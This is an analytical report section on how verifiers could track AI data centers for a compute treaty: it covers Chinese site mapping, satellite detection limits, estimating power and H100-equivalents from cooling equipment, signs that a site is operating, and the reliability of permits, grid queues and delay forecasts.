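Strider, the corporate-records firm, has mapped Chinese AI data centers mainly from public documents. It published the results in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit concerned with competition in technology. Analysts searched for places that Chinese sources called an "intelligence computing center" or a "supercomputing center". They kept sites that were owned by a Chinese organization, publicly announced before March 2025, and described by authoritative Chinese sources as serving machine learning or similar work.

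The analysts found 207 sites, of which 106 were at least partly operational and 101 had only been announced. They recorded each site's address, dates and computing capacity where they could. They also identified 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers, who are very hard to identify from a satellite image.

Strider and SCSP compare their list with a figure from an analyst at a research center affiliated with China's industry ministry, who said the country had begun or finished building more than 250 AI computing centers by mid-2024. The ratio of 207 to 250, or 83 percent, is not a reliable estimate of coverage because at least eight of Strider's sites were announced in 2025, after the analyst's count, and two are in Indonesia and the Philippines. The two-list method can't be used either, because the analyst's figure is a total without site names, so nobody can check which sites the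 two counts share.

Counts of Chinese data centers also depend heavily on the label used. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that in 2023 China had 60 intelligent computing centers, 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large or very large data centers. A search for only the first two labels could miss AI chips in any of the 633 large or very large data centers.

Strider's figures for computing capacity are less complete than its list of sites. Strider counts more than 750 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second), but this includes the full planned size of projects that may take five to ten years to finish. The analysts often could not tell which number format a site's figure used, so the figures may not be comparable. The report gives the number of sites with known capacity as 184 in one place and 170 in another, and its breakdown by status adds up to 168. Strider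 provides its sources only on request, so a verifier would have to obtain them before using any of these numbers.

Public records can still reveal sites that cameras would miss. One of Strider's examples is a computing center 30 meters underwater off Hainan that its builders had publicized. But Strider included only projects that someone had announced, so its search could not have found a site that the Chinese government kept secret. Such a search is better suited to checking whether a declaration leaves out known civilian projects.

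Such a list also goes out of date quickly. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026), SemiAnalysis's account of a September 2026 visit, cites a local report of 22 data center projects in a single industrial zone. Strider's list from 18 months earlier had no more than 16 sites in any entire region. Some of the 22 projects may be ordinary data centers, but a verifier relying on the older list would probably have missed much of this construction.

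Epoch AI combines Chinese records with satellite images. Cottier and Bye describe searching China's main data center hubs broadly, then studying the leading candidates closely. They found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei campus at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one building on that campus will open in December 2026, based on satellite images and a local government notice that the building had completed an official filing. Chinese authorities can restrict foreign access to such records.

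Comparing known sites with chip sales is less reliable in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the country's computing capacity through 2025, and that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled. Because the total is so uncertain, a tracker could not show that it had found every large Chinese site, even if it had.

### Sites that escape notice

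Small sites are the most likely to be missed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may fail below that. Epoch AI finds that sites are already harder to discover below 100 MW. The two figures are compatible because an analyst may be able to recognize an unreported 20 MW data center, but must first pick it out from thousands of buildings. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents, so there is less evidence of where they are.

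On the earlier assumptions, a site at the 10 MW limit, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 28 hours. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations require less computation, finding hidden sites will become impractical before tracking new chips or supervising known sites does. They note that researchers already cannot trace millions of AI chips to a named owner. Many of these chips probably belong to ordinary smaller companies, but some could be at hidden sites.

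A data center's location and age, as well as its size, affect how easy it is to find. One in a city or a converted industrial building may have no cleared land, separate substation or new outer walls for an analyst to notice. If the owner of an older data center replaces its servers with AI chips, a tracker that concentrates on new construction may miss it. Frequent cloud cover can also delay the discovery of a site that would be obvious in a clear image.

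Other methods could fill some of these gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, since chips that run constantly need constant cooling. It also suggests using existing military and intelligence techniques for detecting underground construction. Baker and colleagues propose asking the suppliers of specialized data center equipment for their records. These records could help reveal a small site in an old warehouse, which needs power and cooling equipment even if the outside of the building hasn't changed.

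Baker and colleagues consider satellite images especially useful when inspectors can visit the suspicious sites. They also recommend borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a nuclear facility with its declared design. At an AI data center, inspectors could look for hidden rooms containing undeclared chips, which a tracker would miss even if it had recorded the building correctly.

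The search would be easier if governments tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that verifiers would then need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach those sites afterward. Without such tracking, even a search that found every site could be out of date within months.

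## Estimating a site's power and computing capacity

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which a data center has to remove as fast as its chips produce it. An analyst can therefore measure a site's outdoor cooling equipment on satellite images and work out how much power its computers could use. By also guessing the type of chip, the analyst can estimate the site's computing capacity.

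### From cooling units to megawatts

The analyst first has to identify the type of cooling. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans that blow air over coils of refrigerant. Each chiller at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has 24 fans. The analyst counts the units and their fans, then measures the fans' diameter and each unit's floor space.

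Epoch AI compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model converts the measurements into cooling capacity, the rate at which a unit can remove heat. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

Cooling equipment must remove heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the computers, and the cooling overhead accounts for this extra heat. Cooling capacity should therefore lie between IT power and facility power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence about a site.

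Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From those numbers the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. Epoch AI also found a permit document that puts the capacity of the towers at 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By an industry convention, three gallons per minute make one cooling-tower ton, and one ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

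144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW.

The two results differ by less than 1 percent. But the permit gives a flow of water, and the convention converts that flow to a rate of heat removal by assuming that the towers cool the water by about 10 degrees Fahrenheit. If the real drop is smaller, the towers remove less heat than either result suggests.

The next step, from cooling to IT power, is much less certain at Omaha. With a peak PUE of 1.2, a building that needed all 210.5 MW of its cooling would have at least 175 MW of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, gives each building only 79 MW, and Cleanview's *Omaha* lists the first building at 87 MW. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips, or the towers may run well below their rated capacity. An official enforcing a 100 MW limit on IT power would find the building far over the limit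 by the first calculation but well under it by the database entry. The permit shows that analysts can estimate a cooling tower's capacity from above, but that capacity may be a poor guide to how much cooling the computers need.

### How far wrong the estimates are

Epoch AI's accuracy figures for its cooling model are self-reported. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, but the researchers have not seen errors that large in practice. They describe their results as near-perfect in the two cases where they could obtain the true cooling capacity. In other cases, the model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of reference values such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips.

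That range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. The largest error was higher before the researchers tuned the model using the same reference values. A fairer test would be to tune the model on some of the sites and measure its error on the others. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, so a close match could mean that both methods are wrong in the same direction.

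According to a further analysis by Epoch AI, an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true figure should lie between 71 and 140 MW that often. A Federation of American Scientists report, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's database, gives a wider range for Colossus 1, the first of xAI's two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's calculations for the site ran from roughly 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW.

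Suppose a treaty limits each site to 100 MW of IT power. The table below shows what different estimates would mean. It assumes that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor, that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the verifier knows nothing else about the site.

| Estimated IT power | Range likely to contain the true value (80%) | Chance that the site is over 100 MW |
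|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 MW | 43–84 MW | 3% |
| 90 MW | 64–126 MW | 34% |
| 120 MW | 86–168 MW | 76% |
| 150 MW | 107–210 MW | 94% |
| 190 MW | 136–266 MW | 99% |

About one in four sites estimated at 120 MW would actually be within the limit. The chance of a false accusation is 10 percent at an estimate of 140 MW and falls to 1 percent at about 184 MW. A cautious verifier might ask the operator for an explanation at 120 MW and request an inspection at 140 MW. Accusing the operator from images alone would be reasonable only at 185 MW or more, and the threshold should be higher if Epoch AI overstates its accuracy.

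A 100 MW limit would also lead many operators to build as close to it as they could. If 50 of them built sites of exactly 100 MW, about five would get estimates above 140 MW despite complying. A 150 MW site would have about a 40 percent chance of an estimate below 140 MW and might never be inspected. Cooling estimates are therefore suited to a limit that a violator would have to exceed by a wide margin.

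### Checking one method against another

An analyst who mistakes one type of cooling for another can be wrong by much more than a factor of 1.4. At Fairwater, a Microsoft campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which its researchers considered unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the cooling units were air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water and remove much less heat for the same fan area. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 MW of IT power for the first building. Even with overhead added, that is about a third of the original result. The entry cites satellite images, company disclosures, filings and chip data, but no longer cites the cooling model.

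The researchers caught this error because the answer was absurd. If the same mistake had raised the estimate from 80 to 130 MW, the result would still have looked plausible for a building of that size, and a verifier might have wrongly accused an operator of exceeding a 100 MW limit. Before relying on a cooling estimate, a verifier should ask a second analyst to identify the equipment without seeing the first analyst's answer.

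Other sources can expose mistakes of this kind. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power of each building at Stargate Abilene, based on direct reports, cooling equipment or the number of chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power, and the researchers judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. Across the eight buildings, that range gives a total of about 1.1 to 1.5 GW. So even at an unusually well-documented site, the choice of source could determine whether the campus is judged to be within a limit of, say, 1.3 GW.

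Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that an executive at Oracle, which owns the chips at the site, told investors in September 2026 that six buildings with 618 MW had been delivered. That is 103 MW per building, the same IT power that Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported. This makes Crusoe's figure more credible, although the two companies are working on the same project and may be using the same design figure. It also doesn't test the cooling model.

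The best check on the cooling method comes from Colossus 2, the newer and larger of the two Memphis sites. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a satellite image from September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 MW. SpaceX, which now owns the site, said in a stock-market filing that its first group of about 110,000 processors had approximately 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone and adds 14 percent for other IT equipment, which gives 239 MW. The chiller estimate was therefore 16 percent too low on Epoch AI's reading, or 5 percent too low if SpaceX's figure already included the other equipment.

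By June 2026, Epoch AI had estimated the whole site's IT power at about 850 MW from the cooling equipment, about 900 MW from the gas turbines that supply it, and 946 MW from the filing. Cleanview separately counted an estimated 59 turbines on satellite images in May. Their generating capacity of about 1.3 GW could support about 930 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. The cooling and turbine estimates are especially useful together because an analyst who misjudges the cooling fans has no reason to misjudge the turbines in the same direction.

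Images can also refute a claim that is far too high. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Epoch AI's satellite image showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* in Tom's Hardware. Even if the true figure were 1.4 times that, it would be only 490 MW. Musk had a commercial reason to exaggerate, but a party breaking a limit would have reason to understate its capacity. It could put some of its cooling indoors, which would make an estimate based on the visible equipment too low.

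Comparing substations gives a rougher estimate. At Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists compared two substations of about the same size. The local utility had given the capacity of one as 150 MW, so the federation inferred that the other had about the same capacity. xAI later requested another 150 MW, which is consistent with that estimate. The first substation was delivering 142 MW at the time. The federation also suggests that images of a building's foundations, taken before the roof goes on, might show where the rows of servers will stand.

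### From megawatts to chips

If a company discloses how many chips a building holds, an analyst can estimate IT power without looking at the cooling:

**IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead**

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the surrounding memory, processors and networking. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can seldom use it. Abilene is an exception because Crusoe disclosed a figure of 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. At 103 MW per building, each chip accounts for about 2,060 watts of IT power, of which about 1,800 is server power.

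For most sites, Epoch AI has to run the calculation backwards:

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)**

The two overheads multiply to about 1.74 for one of Nvidia's main Blackwell servers, and Epoch AI uses the same factor for servers from other makers. It infers the chip type from the owner and the date, assuming that companies install chips about three months after buying them. For example, it assumes that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips. It then multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and divides by 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, the speed of one H100, to get H100-equivalents.

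Misreading a data sheet can double an estimate of computing capacity. Nvidia usually advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut for skipping zeros that most AI work can't use, so Epoch AI halves the advertised speeds. Chip names are also confusing. A GB200 contains two B200 chips, and a GB200 NVL72 server contains 72 B200s but only 36 GB200s. People in the industry who mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. A declaration would need to list exact models and define what counts as one chip.

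A site's power is a poor guide to its computing capacity because capacity also depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that each of Google's Omaha buildings has 79 MW of IT power. It estimates that the first, which opened in 2024, has the computing capacity of 40,000 H100s, and that the third, which it thinks opened in June 2026, has that of about 111,000. It projects roughly 400,000 for a fifth building in 2028, ten times the first building's capacity on the same power. A government that tried to limit AI by capping sites at 79 MW would have to keep lowering the cap as chips improved.

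An estimate of a site's computing capacity can depend heavily on guesses about its chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on November 6, 2026, the researchers cut their estimate for Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Their estimate of its power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. They had assumed the site held about 101,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, and now assumed a mixture of about 173,000 chips, nearly half of them Nvidia H20s. Under a limit of 75,000 H100-equivalents, the revision alone would have changed the site's status from violation to compliance.

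Capacity estimates also depend on who is presumed to own the chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI named Meta as the likely chip owner at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, labeling this speculative. The same day, it lowered its projection for the site from about 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A verifier who used either number would be relying on a guess about the owner as well as measurements of the building.

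### Signs of operation at Horinger

A finished building may stand idle for months while the owner waits for chips or power. Epoch AI had few company statements about when the buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia began operating, so it looked for signs of activity in satellite images.

Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling equipment that four buildings could together have 286 MW of IT power. To estimate how much of this Huawei was using, they multiplied each building's capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. That gives about 217 MW. But the occupancy rate is an average for the whole zone, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier.

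Epoch AI judged the first building to be running by June 2025 because it looked complete and some of its cooling fans had colored ghosts around them. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each color. In March 2026 an image showed what seemed to be water vapor above the same building's cooling towers. A second building had towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By May the second building looked finished, its fans were moving and cars were parked in front, so the researchers counted it as running. They added a third in August because its structure was complete and its fans were moving. The fourth had shown no sign of activity.

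Each of these signs could mislead. Engineers turn on fans to test them before any chips arrive. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* notes that a few fans were moving at a Meta site in Alabama but still puts its operating power at zero, because construction was continuing around them. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* finds strong evidence of operation at another Meta site, based on many moving fans and cars at the entrances. The Federation of American Scientists points out that parked cars alone show only that people are there. A lack of vapor also proves little, because plumes are harder to see in warm, dry air.

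Even in Texas, where it had far more information, Epoch AI has been wrong about which buildings were running. It expected two more buildings at Abilene to be working by April 1, 2026, which would have brought the site to 600 MW of facility power. Three weeks later, Oracle said only 200 MW was operational. In its *Changelog*, Epoch AI interprets this as IT power, or about 300 MW for the whole facility, half of what it had expected. SemiAnalysis warns of the same problem in a chart note in *xAI's Colossus 2*, where it says chips start working some time after the data center is operational.

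Cottier and Bye estimate that the three working buildings at Horinger have a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They checked this against Huawei's sales and found that it implies the campus had used about 11 percent of all Ascend 910C chips sold, which is plausible for one of the country's largest sites. This check could have revealed a large overestimate, but it can't narrow the interval much. If China had promised to keep every site below 100,000 H100-equivalents, the estimate couldn't establish whether Horinger complied, because the interval includes values above and below that limit.

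### What thermal images could add

Ordinary satellite images show construction better than they show what happens afterwards, since a finished building changes little on the outside. Thermal images could show this later activity, even at night. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out when a site has started running, but drones have to fly nearby, which a foreign government can prevent.

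SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, takes thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 meters. It began commercial operations in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a sales article for investors, SatVu promises to show which substations and cooling units are active, and to detect the start of operations days or weeks before a public announcement. One image covers 16 square kilometers, enough for most campuses. At 3.5 meters per pixel, one of Google's 5.5-meter fans in Omaha would be about a pixel and a half across, so an analyst could probably tell a warm tower from a cold one but not count its fans.

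SatVu illustrates its method with a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The example is relevant because bitcoin mines also run large numbers of chips around the clock, but it shows which equipment was warm and doesn't estimate power use in megawatts. Estimating power from temperature would be difficult because a roof's temperature also depends on sunshine, wind and insulation, and a cooling tower releases much of its heat in water vapor instead of warming its own surface. The company also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared radiation.

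The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal images of working data centers as a subject for future research. A useful study would compare power estimates from thermal images with hourly readings from several sites whose operators or utilities were willing to share them, and publish the errors. Until someone does this, thermal images are most likely to help with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a building declared empty is in use. A series of images would be more persuasive than one, because a single image shows only the moment the satellite passed over, and an operator who knew the schedule could reduce the load for an hour.

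### Use and tenants

Analysts can't tell from heat and fan movement what the chips are computing, and sometimes they can't tell whether a building is for AI at all. Epoch AI had counted a large tent at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as an AI building, along with five older data centers that it thought Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100s. It had studied the site closely for months before an industry expert familiar with the project told it in April 2026 that the tent was not for AI and that Meta had refitted different data centers. Epoch removed all six buildings, and its estimate of the site's eventual capacity fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

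The tenant is often just as hard to identify. AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and the terms for a particular site are usually secret. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement with SpaceX to use the site's entire capacity, about 276,000 H100-equivalents. The buildings, the chips and their owner stayed the same. If a commitment had capped the computing each AI company could use, all of that capacity would have moved to Anthropic's total when the contract took effect, but satellite images would have shown no change.

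## Checking permits, power supply and construction dates

Builders install cooling equipment near the end of construction, so an analyst who relies on it may learn a site's size only a few months before the site opens. Permits, grid requests and company announcements can appear years earlier, which would give a verifier time to raise a concern in private. But developers finish many planned projects late and abandon others.

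### What each record proves

An announcement shows only that a company wants publicity for a project. The developer Energy Abundance unveiled Data City, a 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW would open in 2026. In the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) found no news of the project since the announcement and no progress on satellite images. APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas in June 2025, with work on the first phase due in early 2026. The company was still looking for a data center developer and customers.

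A grid request gives a location and an amount of power, but a developer can file several requests and build on only one site. An approved air permit is better evidence because the developer has to settle on a site and a design. Even so, Thomas lists 16 data centers with permits for their own power plants that developers have not begun to build. They account for 32.5 GW, more than ten times the 3.1 GW under construction or operating.

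An equipment order is better evidence of a company's plans than of activity at a particular site. Companies have to commit money when they order, and Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard that suppliers of on-site power systems now commonly require 10 to 15 percent in advance. But the equipment may end up at a different site. Fermi America, which plans a huge campus in Amarillo, Texas, bought six turbines that another company had ordered for a different project.

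Cleared land is usually the first physical evidence. Foundations, a steel frame, a roof and outer walls follow, then cooling equipment and substations. Analysts see these stages only when someone has taken a clear image. Epoch AI warns that by the time a new image or permit shows a campus passing 1 GW, its capacity may already be 1.2 or 1.5 GW. If a commitment capped capacity at 1 GW, the campus could be well over the limit before a tracker noticed.

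Installed chillers show that a building may soon be ready, but not that it is running. Nebius, a cloud company, and the developer DataOne planned to have 50 MW working at their campus in Vineland, New Jersey, by September 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues judged from the chillers on the roof that half of this capacity opened around October. Workers were still installing the other half's chillers on December 15. SynMax flew a thermal drone over the building for *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, found cooling units across the whole roof, all of them cold, and concluded that the building was not yet operating. If the roof was complete, the flight probably took place after mid-December, by which time SemiAnalysis believed that about 25 MW was already running. SynMax had the better evidence because it looked for heat.

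Missing equipment can be more conclusive. Core Scientific, another developer, had promised the cloud company CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. An image from October 29 showed several buildings without any chillers at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas. Only two months remained to install them, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients of a delay.

### Grid requests in Texas

Grid operators keep a list, called an interconnection queue, of projects that have asked for a connection. In April 2026 ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large electricity users, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Data centers accounted for over 87 percent of that. The requests total nearly five times the record demand in Texas, which is about 85 GW.

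The queue grew far faster than anyone could have built the projects in it, from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Thomas. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* explains that developers often pursue several sites at once and keep the one that gets power and permits first. A company that needs one 500 MW site might therefore ask for 500 MW in four places and add 2 GW to the queues.

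SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of the data center power requests in Texas to be "phantom" demand. That would still leave at least 46 GW, more than half of the state's record electricity demand. But SemiAnalysis hasn't published the list of projects behind its estimate, so outsiders can't check how it separated real projects from phantom ones.

Requests for power are better evidence when they cost more to make. A Texas law passed in 2025, Senate Bill 6, requires developers to document their control of the site and pay at least $100,000 for a study. It also lets ERCOT cut off large users when the grid is under stress. Speculative requests slowed after the law, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. But $100,000 is a small sum for a 1 GW data center, which Thomas estimates could earn $10 billion or more a year. In Ohio, the utility AEP requires data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of their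 requested capacity for 12 years. Few companies would sign such a contract for a site they didn't expect to use, so a signed contract is much stronger evidence than a place in the Texas queue.

Power plants have the same problem. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of proposed plants from American grid queues in 2025 and added 600 GW, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data reported by S&P Global. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reports that Global Energy Monitor, which tracks energy projects, counted 189 GW of gas power planned at data center sites by mid-2026. Jenny Martos, who wrote Global Energy Monitor's report, said it was "nearly impossible" to guess which proposals had a real chance. Thomas found only about 90 GW of planned on-site power around the same time, even though that total included fuel cells as well as gas engines and turbines.

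A grid connection queue can also miss sites, because some developers generate their own power first and connect to the grid years later, if at all. A verifier could use the queue as a list of places to watch, but a region with few requests might still have a large data center running on its own gas generators.

### SynMax's test of its own forecasts

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* tests how well satellite monitoring predicts delays. The results are the firm's own and come from a single snapshot, dated September 8, 2025. On that date IIR, which supplies SynMax with project data, listed 168 data center projects totaling 11 GW due to open by June 30, 2026. Only 5.5 GW opened on time.

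SynMax compares each project's progress with how long similar construction took in the past, then calculates an earliest, median and latest completion date. If IIR reports an opening date before SynMax's earliest date, that date is unrealistic because workers couldn't finish the building in time. SynMax apparently counts its forecast as a success if the project then misses that date.

| Reported opening date | Projects that slipped | Capacity that slipped | Average delay |
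|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 11 of 12 (92%) | 2.2 of 2.2 GW (99%) | 282 days |
| Between its earliest and median dates | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2.6 of 3.3 GW (79%) | 106 days |
| Before its median date | 66 of 100 (66%) | 5.2 of 7.5 GW (69%) | 192 days |
| All projects on the list | not published | 5.5 of 11 GW (50%) | not published |

These success rates look less impressive given that predicting a delay for every project would have been correct for about half the capacity. SynMax was correct for 69 percent of the capacity in its largest group, but the other 2.3 GW opened on time. It did far better with projects due before its earliest date, but there were only 12 of these, so its long-run success rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 99 percent.

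The groups must overlap, because their capacities add up to 13 GW on an 11 GW list. By their descriptions, the first two groups should make up the third, but they contain 51 projects and the third contains 100. If the third includes all 51, 24 of the remaining 49 slipped, which is no better than a coin toss, and those 24 account for only 0.4 of 2.0 GW. Most of SynMax's success in the largest group would then come from the two smaller groups.

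SynMax's forecasts seem more useful for projects it did not expect to be late. Outside the largest group, the list had 68 projects with about 3.5 GW of capacity. The largest group accounted for 5.2 of the 5.5 GW that was delayed, so only about 0.3 GW of the other projects' capacity was late, and roughly 90 percent opened on time. SynMax doesn't advertise this result, and it depends on subtracting rounded figures, but it suggests that the monitoring separated reliable dates from doubtful ones fairly well.

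Another weakness of the test is that SynMax predicts when construction will finish but checks its predictions against reported startup dates, which usually give only the quarter. If a developer reports an opening before the chips are running, SynMax still uses that date. SynMax also chose which vintage to publish. Subscribers can repeat the analysis with the September list, and a government with a subscription could run the same test on other vintages.

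Another 5.3 GW came from projects that were not on the September list. SynMax gives the total that opened as 10 GW, though the two parts add up to 10.8 GW. The list's total of 11 GW was therefore almost right, even though half of that capacity was late. An investor forecasting demand for electrical equipment could have relied on the list, but a verifier checking individual sites would have expected 5.5 GW that did not open on time and missed 5.3 GW that did. SynMax says it eventually monitored most of the added projects.

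When checking a promise not to build, the worst error would be to miss a site that opens earlier than the tracker's estimate allows. One of the 12 projects whose reported dates were judged impossible did open on time, but it was only 30 MW. The published results don't show how often projects opened before their reported dates, because SynMax designed the test for customers who worry about delays.

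### The dispute over delays in 2026

In February 2026, Sightline Climate (2026) predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due that year would not open by the end of the year. The firm counted at least 16 GW due worldwide, at about 140 sites larger than 50 MW. Only 5 GW of that was under construction, although large data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26 percent of expected capacity had been late. Olivia Wang, who wrote the analysis, expected worse in 2026 because developers had planned the 2025 projects before the shortages of labor and equipment.

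In an April 1 article about shortages of electrical equipment, Bloomberg (2026) used Sightline's data to report that up to 12 GW was due in the United States, with a third of it under construction, and that almost half of the year's planned data centers were "expected to be delayed or canceled". Tom's Hardware presented the prediction as fact in its headline, *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, and TechSpot applied Sightline's worldwide range to the United States alone. Latitude Media had reported in February that Sightline had found only nine canceled projects in its whole database.

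Two weeks later the Financial Times published SynMax's figures. Almost 40 percent of American projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes these as delays of more than three months. One example was a ten-building campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. It was due in the second half of 2026, but images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of building on only one. SynMax thought one building might open by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle said their projects were on schedule.

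Thomas later found five buildings going up at Shackelford but no power equipment on satellite images, and expected most of the power to arrive in 2027 at the earliest. Construction had clearly sped up, but the missing equipment and the 2027 estimate support SynMax's doubts about the original date.

Knuhtsen and colleagues published their rebuttal on June 18 for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast. Over the previous six months, the firm had changed its end-of-2026 forecast for hyperscalers' own data centers in North America by about 1 percent, and its forecast for data centers that developers build for tenants by less than 5 percent. They argued that Sightline's list gave too much weight to large, speculative projects from inexperienced developers. They also said the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction.

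Much of the dispute comes from what each firm counts as a delay. If a developer with no customer or grid connection announces 300 MW for 2026, a tracker that accepts the announced date will later record 300 MW as delayed. SemiAnalysis puts such projects in 2028 or later, so its forecast doesn't change when nothing opens in 2026. Some public estimates contain a worse error, listing all 1.2 GW of the Cloudburst campus in San Marcos, Texas, as due in 2026 when its developer had promised only 50 MW. That error alone would add 1.15 GW of false delays, nearly a tenth of the 12 GW that Bloomberg reported.

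The firms also count different sites. Sightline leaves out smaller sites and those announced before 2024, while SemiAnalysis tries to include them. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* forecast 21 GW of new American capacity in 2026, 9 GW more than Sightline's 12 GW. The SemiAnalysis forecast is of electricity demand, so it may include cooling and other overhead. At a peak PUE of 1.3, 21 GW of total power is about 16 GW of IT power. If Sightline's figure is IT power, the difference in units would explain about 5 GW of the gap, and the choice of sites would explain the other 4 GW. If both figures are total power, the whole gap comes from the choice of sites and their opening dates.

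"Under construction" can mean different things. Sightline's 5 GW covers only sites due in 2026, while SemiAnalysis may be counting buildings due later. Knuhtsen and colleagues compare Sightline's 5 GW, a worldwide figure, with the 12 GW due in the United States. Bloomberg's "a third" of that 12 GW would be about 4 GW. Thomas puts on-site power under construction at 1.1 GW in one passage and about 7.8 GW in another, because the larger figure includes planned power plants at any data center where building has started. Anyone drafting a commitment to freeze sites "under construction" would need to specify whether the term refers to the building or its power plant.

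SynMax's test partly supports both sides. Half of the 11 GW on its September list was late, in line with Sightline's prediction. But sites that weren't on the list made up for nearly all of the shortfall, as SemiAnalysis would expect. About 10 GW opened during the test, which covers less than ten months, whereas Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline counted nearly 6 GW worldwide for all of 2025. SynMax may include smaller sites, but the comparison suggests that Sightline's list left out many real projects. A verifier could reasonably believe both that half of the announced capacity would be late and that total construction was still close to forecasts.

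SemiAnalysis's forecast changed little, which shows that the firm was consistent but not that it was right. A fairer test would compare, site by site, the January 2026 version of the forecast with what had opened by December 31. Sightline does not appear to have replied publicly, but Wang had already told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies. She also told Axios that 2026 was on track for a record, so she and SemiAnalysis agreed that construction was growing.

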